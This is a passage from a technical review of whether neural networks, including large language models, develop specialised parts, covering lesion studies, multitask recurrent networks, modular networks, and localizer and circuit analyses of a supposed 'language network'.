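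Engineers designed the 6502 so that every program could use the same general-purpose circuits. Evolution or training might instead produce parts that serve one common task, and Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than their chip. A part of a language model devoted to one task is therefore more plausible than a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong. But training alone doesn't show that such parts exist. Plaut's network was also trained, and lesions to it still suggested a division that wasn't there.

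The chip also has little of the redundancy found in brains and trained networks. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) illustrates redundancy with an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for a missing one but nobody can cover for the whole section. Since later layers of a transformer can compensate for a deleted one, a lesion with no effect is weak evidence that the part does nothing. A large and selective loss is more informative, because it shows that the rest of the network did not compensate, but it still doesn't show what the part was doing.

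Single transistors may also be the wrong scale for lesions. Removing the console's entire graphics chip would presumably stop the picture in every game but leave the processor's arithmetic intact, so "graphics" would be a good name for the lost function. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions might roughly separate functions, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it. The right scale is harder to choose in trained networks. Engineers can list the transistors that make up an adder, but nobody knows in advance whether the meaningful part of a language model is a unit, an attention head, a layer or a pattern spread over thousands of units.

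Better-chosen tasks might also reveal the real parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They think better theories would have helped too, since someone who knew that the chip has adders could have searched for them. In the invented adder, sorting the failures by whether the sum involves carrying reveals what the broken part did, while sorting them by game is misleading. Researchers can run much finer tests on language models than whole games allow, because they can write thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect. But they need to think of the right distinction, and someone who has never heard of carrying may not sort the sums that way.

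### Artificial networks as test beds

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on machines with known workings before relying on those methods to study the brain. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are better suited to this than a chip. Their units combine weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and researchers can record or change any of them.

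Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand what procedure a trained network has learned. A researcher who already knows that a chip contains adders may credit a method with finding them when the result depended mostly on that knowledge. She proposes that researchers use a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then test the hypothesis with new experiments on the same network. In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and Bau also call for testing neuroscience methods on artificial networks.

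According to Lindsay, several such tests on artificial networks found that how selectively single units respond matters much less to performance than neuroscientists' emphasis on it would suggest. In some cases, stronger selectivity went with worse performance. Apparent tuning can therefore be misleading in artificial networks as well as on the chip, where some transistors seemed tuned to brightness.

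When the right answer isn't known, a wrong hypothesis can survive if new experiments are too similar to the old ones. The models that predicted a simulated zebrafish's activity almost perfectly, for instance, failed only when researchers gave them new kinds of stimuli. A claim based on lesions can be checked with a new task for which the possible descriptions of the damaged part predict different results. Suppose a third game adds 5 + 7. The broken adder gives 2, as someone who had identified the damaged part as the carry circuit would expect, whereas someone who had named it the "game A circuit" would expect the game to run without it and get 12.

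## Specialised parts in small networks trained on several tasks

To learn why training produces specialised parts, researchers train small networks on tasks they choose, change one condition at a time and check whether separate specialised parts still form. Damaging a network can suggest that a part is specialised, but it doesn't explain why training produced it.

The modularity discussed so far is functional, meaning that different parts of the network do different jobs. A network can also have structural modularity, meaning that its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A structurally modular network is not necessarily functionally modular, because two groups could do the same job.

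### Faces and objects

One possible reason the brain has a separate area for faces is that recognising faces and recognising objects call for different features. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues tested this idea in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022). They trained one convolutional network to tell people apart and another of the same design to tell kinds of object apart. Each did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it. *A tale of two lexica* reports a similar result for networks that process words, where features learned for one task worked poorly for another.

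Dobs and colleagues then trained a third network on faces and objects together. The tasks shared every layer up to the final outputs, and the design reserved no units for faces. In each layer, the researchers ranked the filters by how much each task depended on them, removed the highest-ranked ones and tested the network on both tasks again. Removing the top face filters harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the top object filters did the reverse.

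Removing the filters that matter most for faces is bound to harm face recognition. The informative result is that object recognition largely survived. It would have suffered too if the same filters had also mattered most for objects.

The two tasks used much the same filters in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and separated further towards the end. Some separation near the end is likely in any network with two sets of outputs, since the last filters may need to feed only one set. However, the tasks separated less when Dobs and colleagues replaced faces with types of food or models of car, although these networks also had two sets of outputs. This fits the idea that tasks separate when they need conflicting features. Photographs of faces also look unlike photographs of most other things, so the images themselves may contribute to the separation.

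Tasks that a network handles in separate parts can still influence each other. Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on various combinations of face and object tasks to study why people see faces in things like plug sockets (*Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*). Networks that had learned to categorise objects represented these illusory faces more like the human brain does.

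### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single network on twenty tasks that neuroscientists use with laboratory animals. The network is recurrent, meaning its 256 main units feed their activity back to one another, which lets it remember things. In the simplest task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus. In the "anti" version it responds in the opposite direction, and in other versions it has to wait, compare two stimuli or ignore one of them. A separate input indicates which task to do.

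To see which units each task used, the researchers measured how much a unit's activity varied when only the stimulus changed. They called this the task variance. A unit that behaves the same way whatever the stimulus has a task variance of zero, however active it is. For any two tasks, a unit's preference is then

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

so a unit with a variance of 3 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.5, and a unit that varies only in task A scores 1.

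The units fell into about 15 clusters, most of which served several related tasks. One cluster specialised in the anti tasks. Another served both perceptual decisions and tasks that required comparing a stimulus with one held in memory, which suggests that the network used some of the same mechanisms for both.

The clearest lesion results came from two tasks in which the network receives two stimuli and has to judge one while ignoring the other. Silencing one group of units stopped the network from judging the first stimulus in these tasks, and silencing another group stopped it from judging the second. Silencing a third group, which was active in both tasks, impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

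Lesions like these can mislead, as the microprocessor study showed, but here the researchers also looked at the connections. The first two groups inhibited each other, and both excited the third. The input that signalled the task of judging the second stimulus strongly inhibited the group for the first. The connections therefore explain, independently of the lesions, how each of the first two groups could select one stimulus and pass it to the third, which makes the decision.

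The clusters also depended on whether the tasks were learned together or in sequence. The network had practised all twenty tasks in random alternation, whereas animals usually learn tasks one after another. When the researchers trained networks on the tasks in sequence, using a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks, the two selection tasks shared many more units. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks resembled these sequentially trained networks more than the clustered ones. Clusters in a network that learned everything at once are therefore weak evidence that an animal's brain has them.

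A more recent study, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, applied the task-variance method to networks trained on five kinds of economic choice. The number of clusters varied slightly between networks, but every network had one cluster that was active in all five tasks and others that specialised in one or two.

### Clusters that the measure misses

Yang's group trained 256 networks with different settings and found from 2 to 30 clusters per network, the lowest and highest numbers their method allowed. The activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its activity, affected this number most. Among networks using either of two functions that never go below zero and can rise without limit, more than 80% had over five clusters. Among those using either tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh with the negative half cut off, about 80% had only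 two.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) reported in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that the tanh networks did have specialised parts. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and compared the tasks with one another instead of sorting the units. The same groups of tasks appeared in the tanh networks, but the specialisation did not correspond to single units.

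Two units can keep two tasks separate by carrying one task in the sum of their activities and the other in the difference, much as the mouse's visual cortex separates images from movement. Suppose the activities of both units rise and fall together between −0.5 and 0.5 in task A, while in task B one rises as the other falls. Removing the sum and leaving the difference would stop only task A. Tests of single units would not reveal this specialisation, because each unit has a preference score of 0 and silencing either one harms both tasks.

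Driscoll and colleagues think units that can't go negative discourage this arrangement because training also penalised high activity. Such units could both rise and fall only by staying partly active all the time, so giving each pattern its own units incurs less of a penalty. That may not be the whole explanation, because the cut-off version of tanh can't go negative either, and most of the 2019 networks that used it had only two clusters. The cut-off tanh also levels off at a maximum, which may matter, or the difference may come from other settings.

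Failing to find specialised units therefore doesn't show that a network lacks specialised parts. For the same reason, a map that groups units into "areas" can depend on a technical choice unrelated to the tasks.

### Patterns that several tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues propose describing these networks by their "dynamical motifs", recurring patterns in how their activity changes over time. To find them, they looked for fixed points, which are states of activity that a network stays in while its input is constant. Many tasks require remembering a direction, which the networks did using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. A stimulus moves the activity towards one place on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus disappears.

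When the signal to respond arrives, the ring turns so that its activity begins to drive the output, which it had not affected until then. The same ring stores the memory and produces the response. Someone who recorded it only during the delay might call it a memory system, or a motor system if they recorded only during the response.

Different tasks can use the same ring. The researchers gradually changed the input that announces one task into the input that announces another, and traced the fixed points at each step. If the points moved smoothly, without appearing, vanishing or changing from stable to unstable, the researchers counted the motif as shared. Two tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, although one required a response towards that direction and the other a response away from it. The method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't,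 because fixed points that don't move smoothly along one path between the two inputs might do so along another.

The motifs also explain why silencing one cluster of units harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the fixed points hardly changed while the stimulus was on, but the ring no longer rotated properly when it was time to respond. Describing the cluster as needed to convert a stored direction into a response is more exact than naming it after a task, and it predicts which period of a task silencing should impair.

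Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could reuse the motifs to learn a new task. They first trained networks on two tasks, one that required applying a "respond the opposite way" rule immediately and one that required remembering a direction. They then froze the existing connections and trained only those from a new input, which signalled a task that required both abilities. These networks learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks had not included the "opposite" rule learned slowly and unevenly.

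Two recent sets of brain recordings suggest that animals reuse patterns of activity too. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that tasks shared representations, and that individual neurons in all five recorded regions responded to several features of a task at once. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* also found shared patterns, but in the neurons behind them, certain combinations of responses occurred more often than chance would predict. The findings are compatible, because a neuron can respond to several things and still belong to a recognisable type.

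### Adding twice

Networks don't always reuse what they have learned. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested separately whether a network uses different parts for different operations (specialisation) and whether it uses the same part each time it needs the same operation (reuse). A calculator with one adder and one multiplier does both, while one with a separate adder for every pair of keys specialises in a sense but doesn't reuse anything.

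Their method works on individual weights, because two operations can pass through the same units along different connections. They train a network, freeze it and then train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask has to preserve performance on one chosen task while keeping as few weights as possible:

minimise (error on the chosen task) + α · Σ l

where l is a number for each weight that rises with its chance of being kept, and α sets the pressure to remove weights. The surviving weights are the part that can do the task.

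The first experiment tested whether a network would specialise by operation. The network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the answer, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the middle layers than in the input and output layers, so the network tended to specialise. When the researchers kept only the addition weights in a simple feedforward network and gave it multiplication problems, it usually added the numbers.

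The apparent overlap between addition and multiplication depended on how it was measured. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if it used every addition weight, the overlap would be only 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights used, but 100% of those used for addition.

For reuse, the researchers gave a network four numbers and asked for two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could have served for both. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the results were:

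| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those the mask kept for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 2% | 100% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two almost independent places. The last row also shows that the full network relied on the weights the mask found, because removing them destroyed its performance on the first sum. This answers the possible objection that a trained mask might find weights that can do the task but that the full network doesn't use.

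Masks for the second sum showed the reverse pattern, so two parts that perform the same operation showed a nearly perfect double dissociation. A researcher who knew only the lesion results might reasonably look for two different functions, even though both parts do addition.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same operation. To reuse an adder, a network must bring the numbers to it in a common format and send the answer to the right place, which seems hard for ordinary networks to learn. This also explains why Driscoll's networks could share so much. The 15 tasks all used the same stimulus inputs and outputs, so the networks did not have this problem.

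The researchers also found exclusive weights in networks trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. These weights mattered for one class and hardly at all for the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Because exclusive weights can form even for aeroplanes, having them for faces doesn't by itself make a network brain-like.

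### How far the wiring has to be divided

These networks developed separate functions without anyone dividing their wiring in advance. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead built networks from two modules, each densely connected inside, and varied the number of connections between them to see when the modules' functions would separate.

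Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the digits are both odd or both even, the network must output one of them, and otherwise the other. The task is well suited to a division of labour, because each module can classify its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, namely whether that module's digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard statistic, Q, which compares the connections inside groups with the number expected if the network were wired at random. For two equal modules with a fraction p of the possible connections between them,

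Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q runs from 0, when everything is connected, to 0.5, when the modules are completely separate. With 25 units in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction:

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.50 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: they trained probes to read each digit from each module, silenced one module at a time, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, then rose sharply close to the maximum. The rise looks sudden partly because Q hardly changes as the number of connections between the modules falls from 69 to one. Specialisation increases more gradually when plotted against the number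 of connections, but the modules still need to be nearly cut off from each other before their functions clearly separate.

So divided wiring doesn't guarantee divided functions, and functions can also divide without it. Every unit in Driscoll's networks could connect to every other, and the training didn't encourage modules, yet silencing a cluster of units could harm performance on one set of tasks without affecting the rest. Béna and Goodman also cite studies in which specialised functions emerged in networks without modular structure.

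The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since one digit then helps to predict the other, and when both modules received both digits as input. A narrow layer between the modules and the output increased specialisation, and so did a common output fed by both modules.

When each module instead had its own output and the network used the more confident module's answer, specialisation fell. But in many of these networks, the answer always came from one module, and the other supplied it with information. This is also a division of labour, but the measures didn't detect it because they only tested which module held information about which digit.

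Specialisation could change while a network processed a single example. When the modules had many connections, they stopped specialising in their own digits as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, the module meant for the missing digit started to represent the visible one. A label such as "the module for the first digit" may therefore stop being accurate partway through an example.

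### Scarce resources and competition

Béna and Goodman found that smaller modules specialised more. A module with enough units can recognise both digits, but if it is too small, the other module has to recognise one of them. Module size had the most influence on specialisation when both modules received both digits. When each received only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered more.

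Csordás and colleagues found that a shortage of unused weights had nearly the opposite effect. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. They always let the first layer relearn, so it could have unscrambled the pixels for each task and passed the result to the existing later layers. But the network mostly used fresh weights for each task and began to share old ones only when it ran out of unused weights. When they deliberately favoured the old weights, the later layers shared many of them, so sharing was possible even though ordinary training produced little of it.

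The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of specialisation. A shortage of units can force two modules to divide a task that neither could do alone. A shortage of weights can also prevent a network from keeping a separate copy of the same operation for each task. Networks with ample resources can still share operations, as Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in networks almost ten times larger and without noise.

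Researchers who want specialised modules therefore need more than a modular design. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes this point mathematically, using simple linear networks to work out what modules need in order to specialise in useful parts of a dataset. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of units compete for inputs, so that only a few groups handled each one. The groups came to respond to particular classes of input, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network. Forcing the weights into separate clusters, by contrast, lowered accuracy and produced groups with no meaningful roles.

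## The search for a "language network" inside language models

Small networks can develop specialised parts that nobody designed, so a large language model may have them too. But it has hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers need a way to choose which to study. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the brain, and they use a test called a localizer to find a person's language areas. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the same localizer to language models and reported that every model tested has units that behave like the brain's language network.

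### From the scanner to the model

The human localizer compares reading sentences with reading lists of made-up words, like "pront" and "blay". Both involve recognising letters, so areas that only recognise letters respond about equally to both, and the comparison excludes them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave their models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words, all from the human experiments. After each layer, they recorded every number in the residual stream at the last token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in this sense. They then ranked the units by how much larger their activations were for sentences than for lists, ignoring plus and minus signs, using a statistic called Welch's t:

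t = (mean for sentences − mean for lists) / √(variance for sentences / 240 + variance for lists / 240)

Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on lists, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. Its t is 1/0.046, or about 22. Another unit averages 40 on sentences and 38 on lists, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is twice as large, but t is only about 2.2 because the unit varies so much from one text to the next. The researchers called the units with the highest t, at most 1% of the total, the model's language network.

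Two details affect how to interpret these units. Tokenizers split made-up words into more pieces than ordinary words, so the researchers cut every text off at 12 tokens. The models therefore probably processed most of each sentence but only the first few items of each list. The units are entries in the residual stream, not neurons inside an MLP, so removing one after layer 10 erases whatever layers 0 to 10 had added to that entry. This is more drastic than silencing a single neuron.

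### What happens when the units are removed

The researchers removed the selected units from ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of units, chosen at random from the rest. They tested the models on two sets of grammar questions, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks.

They also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. They used one to find the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task, by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They used the other to find areas involved in theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) by comparing stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an out-of-date photograph or map. They then removed the units that these localizers picked out and tested the models on mathematics questions and on questions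 about where a character thinks an object is.

The averages below come from the published scores of the ten models in each experiment:

| Test | Undamaged | Localizer's top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Beliefs | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

The effect on language is large and appears in all ten models. Several models fell to between 49 and 54 on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50. Given "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral model repeated "fool" over and over, while the version with random damage still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing 0.125% of the units lowered the average language score to 61, although Llama 3.1 8B lost less than two points at that level.

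EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), a news article from the university where several of the researchers work, quotes AlKhamissi as saying that "probably less than 100 neurons or so", about 1% of units, are extremely relevant to language. But in the ten models, 1% is between 368 and 2,048 units, and even 0.125% is fewer than 100 units in only three of them.

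The selected units also responded to new material much as the brain's language areas do. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with made-up content words, and least to scrambled made-up words. They also responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic or computer code. Very small sets of selected units predicted brain recordings better than random sets did, but with 1% of the units the difference was not significant.

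The other two localizers gave mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for mathematics in three of the ten models and for beliefs in four. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the units from the hard-sums localizer lowered the mathematics score from 40 to 32, while removing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing either set lowered the score by about nine points. Some models also had little mathematical ability to lose. Falcon-7B scored 24.8 before any units were removed, and guessing scores 25.

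The results for beliefs are even harder to interpret. Removing the selected units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on false beliefs from 51 to 18 but raised its score on true beliefs from 86 to 98, and random damage had almost the same two effects. A model that always named the object's real location would also do badly on false beliefs and well on true ones, so the damage may only have changed which answer the model tended to give, rather than impairing its social understanding.

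### The social and mathematical localizers in larger models

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the second half of this work in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), using 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They used three tests of false beliefs and three of mathematical and visual reasoning. In separate runs, they set 1% of each model's units to zero, choosing the localizer's highest-ranked units, its lowest-ranked units, or random ones.

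Removing the highest-ranked units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units hurt performance significantly more than removing the highest-ranked or random ones. On all three tests of false beliefs, units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more than units from the social one. If the localizers had found separate parts for social and mathematical reasoning, the social units should have mattered more on these tests.

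The lowest-ranked units may not be a good control, though. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but they ranked units by t, which is negative when a unit responds more strongly to the comparison texts. A unit that averages 1 on hard sums and 3 on easy sums would rank near the bottom, even though it responds strongly to arithmetic. This could explain why removing such units hurts mathematics. Units with a t close to zero would be a better control. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and its result was also negative.

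The failure may be partly due to the small number of stories in the social localizer, which uses only ten of each kind. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,310 would pass a t-test at the 1% level by chance, and the localizer selects the same number because it takes the top 1% of units. It would therefore return a full set of "theory of mind units" even if no unit had anything to do with beliefs. The same stories are enough in a brain because the relevant activity covers a whole region.

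Jamaa and colleagues suggest using larger and more varied sets of stimuli, and recording from inside the layers as well as after them. They did not retest the language localizer, so their results do not challenge the main finding about language. But they show that a localizer that works on brains may not work on a model, even with the same stimuli and statistics.

### Zero is not the same as average

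In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object to the language finding itself. They argue that setting activations to zero can ruin a model for reasons unrelated to language.

Suppose a unit's activation is 9, 10 or 11, depending on the text, and a later part of the network subtracts 10 from it:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
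|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activation | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Later part receives | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later part receives, unit set to its average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later part receives, unit set to zero | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Setting a unit to its average and setting it to zero both remove the information it carries about which text the model is reading. The average is close to the values that the later part of the model received in training. Zero can be far outside that range, which makes the later part's behavior unpredictable. If a unit's average is already close to zero, the two methods have nearly the same effect.

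Averages can be unnatural too. If a unit's activation is −5 and 5 equally often, its average is 0, a value it never takes. Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace an activation with its value on a different text, which is at least a value the model produces.

Hanna and colleagues also think that a method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick out outliers, units whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing those values less precisely can be disastrous for a model. The models may therefore have collapsed because they lost their outliers, whether or not those units have anything to do with language.

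Because layers rescale the residual stream before using it, removing an outlier can distort the other entries. Suppose the stream has 100 entries of size 1 and one of size 20. Its length is √(100 + 400), or about 22.4. Setting the large entry to zero reduces the length to 10, so rescaling makes every other entry more than twice as large as it should be.

The objection is partly weakened because large activations alone do not give a unit a high t. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and the spread by 20, which leaves t unchanged. To rank highly, an outlier would have to respond consistently more to sentences than to lists. That is possible, and it would be easy to check whether the selected units include the known outliers. One of AlKhamissi's controls suggests that removing units outside the selected set can also harm a model. In Gemma-2B, removing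 random units from outside the set lowered the language score from 70 to 60, while in the other models random removal lowered it by at most three points.

Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for not checking whether removing its claimed "core linguistic region" from models' weights harmed language in particular. The same criticism applies to the language network, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether models without their language units could still do mathematics. They write that such a model can't perform any task presented in words because it can't understand its input. But in the EPFL news article, Martin Schrimpf, a senior member of the team, compares the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language and keep everything else. He adds that the models could probably still do other things well, but says "we didn't test this".

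### Units for grammar

AlKhamissi's group doesn't seem to have replied to Hanna and colleagues directly. The closest thing to a reply is a study of grammar co-written by Greta Tuckute, who also worked on the original paper. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied the same ranking method to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones for each of the 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, such as subject-verb agreement ("the keys are" against "the keys is").

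The researchers first tested whether the selected units were stable. For each pattern, they divided the sentences into two halves and picked the top 1% of units from each. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They then repeated the test using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what two random selections would share. If the ranking simply favoured outliers, the same units would still have ranked highest in both halves. This is good evidence that outliers don't explain the grammar units. It doesn't rule them out as an explanation for the original language units, because an outlier could respond differently to sentences and lists of made-up words without responding to grammar.

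The evidence from damage is less clear. The figures below are average losses in accuracy on the grammar questions:

| Units removed | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Removing the selected units does over four times as much harm as removing random ones at 1%, but only about 1.2 times as much at 5%. Some of this drop is expected, since the lower-ranked units in a larger selection should matter less to grammar. But removing random units also becomes much more harmful, with the damage rising from 1.68 to 12.72. At 5%, most of the effect of removing "grammar units" would have occurred after removing almost any units.

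The losses at 1% also varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points, Mistral 12.72, and DeepSeek only 0.76. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost about 3.9 points on average.

The last row of the table does not answer the objection about zeroing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave every removed unit the same value, the average over all units in all layers, rather than the unit's own average. In most of the models this value was almost exactly zero, so a unit that is normally near 10 was still set to roughly zero. This would explain why the results for five of the seven models correlated almost perfectly with those from ordinary zeroing. Giving each unit its own average would be a small change to the experiment and much more informative.

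The study's main finding is that different types of agreement use some of the same units. The study looked at agreement between subjects and verbs, between words like "these" and their nouns, and between pronouns such as "herself" and the people they refer to. These types shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical patterns. The same kind of sharing appeared in Russian and Chinese, though less consistently.

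Some of the shared units may respond to more than grammar. The researchers selected units using sentences in which replacing a noun or verb made the sentence odd but not ungrammatical. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only a little below the lowest figure for two types of agreement.

No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns in any model. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general-purpose grammar units. "Agreement units" would therefore be a more specific and better-supported name than "grammar network".

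### Circuits for grammar, facts and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in a different way. They started with the distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues. Formal competence covers grammar, the forms of words and basic word meanings. In people, Mahowald and colleagues define it as the computations that take place in the language network. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. If a model has a brain-like language network, formal tasks should use largely the same parts of the model, and functional tasks should depend on other parts.

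The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five formal and five functional tasks. One formal task was to pluralize an invented word, such as changing one "trult" to two "trults". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, keeping track of which object is in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to do the task. The method for subject-verb agreement works like this:

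1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", and on "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is".
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference. The estimate multiplies the change in what one part sends by how sensitive the model's preference for "are" is to what the next part receives.
3. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects. Run the first sentence again, with every other connection carrying its value from the second sentence.
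4. Keep adding connections until the circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

The score in the last step is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance on the second sentence) / (full performance − performance on the second sentence)

If the model prefers "are" by 0.8 on the first sentence and by −0.8 on the second, a circuit that prefers "are" by 0.56 has a faithfulness of (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.85.

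This avoids both problems with the localizer experiments, because the replacement values are ones the model produces on real text, and the circuit has to be sufficient for the task as well as necessary. The circuits were small, ranging from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3% for a task about the colours of objects.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. The medians were:

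| Tasks compared | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap gives little support to the idea of a single language network. Formal tasks share slightly more with one another than with functional tasks, but still very little. The highest overlaps were between closely similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation had an average overlap of 0.27.

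Differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap, as they did for addition and multiplication in small networks. The circuits for agreement and coloured objects could overlap by at most the ratio of their sizes, 0.71/3, or 0.24. But formal tasks don't all have small circuits, so size doesn't explain why the circuits for formal tasks aren't more alike.

Much of the overlap between the circuits comes from a set of connections between MLPs that runs through every layer and belongs to all of the circuits. Sums like "25 + 3 =" and a task that involved repeating random tokens still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, so the overlap isn't there just because the functional tasks are written in words.

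The division between formal and functional tasks is clearer when measured by faithfulness. A circuit for one formal task performs better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The division was stronger when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. In the version they published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though no single task needs all of them. Median faithfulness between formal tasks is still low, at 0.11, which means that a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task.

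These results don't directly contradict the localizer study, because the two methods measure different things. Units that help the model read any sentence, if there are any, would be equally active for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", so their estimated contribution to the difference would be zero and they would not appear in the circuit. Comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences would miss them for the same reason. Of the three methods, only comparing sentences with lists of made-up words could find them. So a model could have parts that support language in general and still use mostly different connections for plurals, pronouns and word meanings. Hanna and colleagues have good evidence against a single mechanism for the formal tasks, but weaker evidence against a shared system that all those tasks depend on.

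### What the name has earned

The word "language" in "language network" is partly justified. The selected units respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, arithmetic or code, and this difference holds up on new examples. Zeroing them also stops all ten models from producing normal language, while zeroing random units usually doesn't. But nobody has shown that the damage from zeroing these units is specific to language, so the models may need them for other tasks too.

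The word "network" suggests that the units belong together and have a boundary, as the brain's language areas are supposed to. In the models, the researchers set the boundary by deciding to keep 1% of the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a related problem with units for particular human languages. In 17 models, removing units selected for Chinese always harmed Chinese more than English, but which language had clearly separate units, and how cleanly they separated, depended on how the researchers measured a unit's importance.

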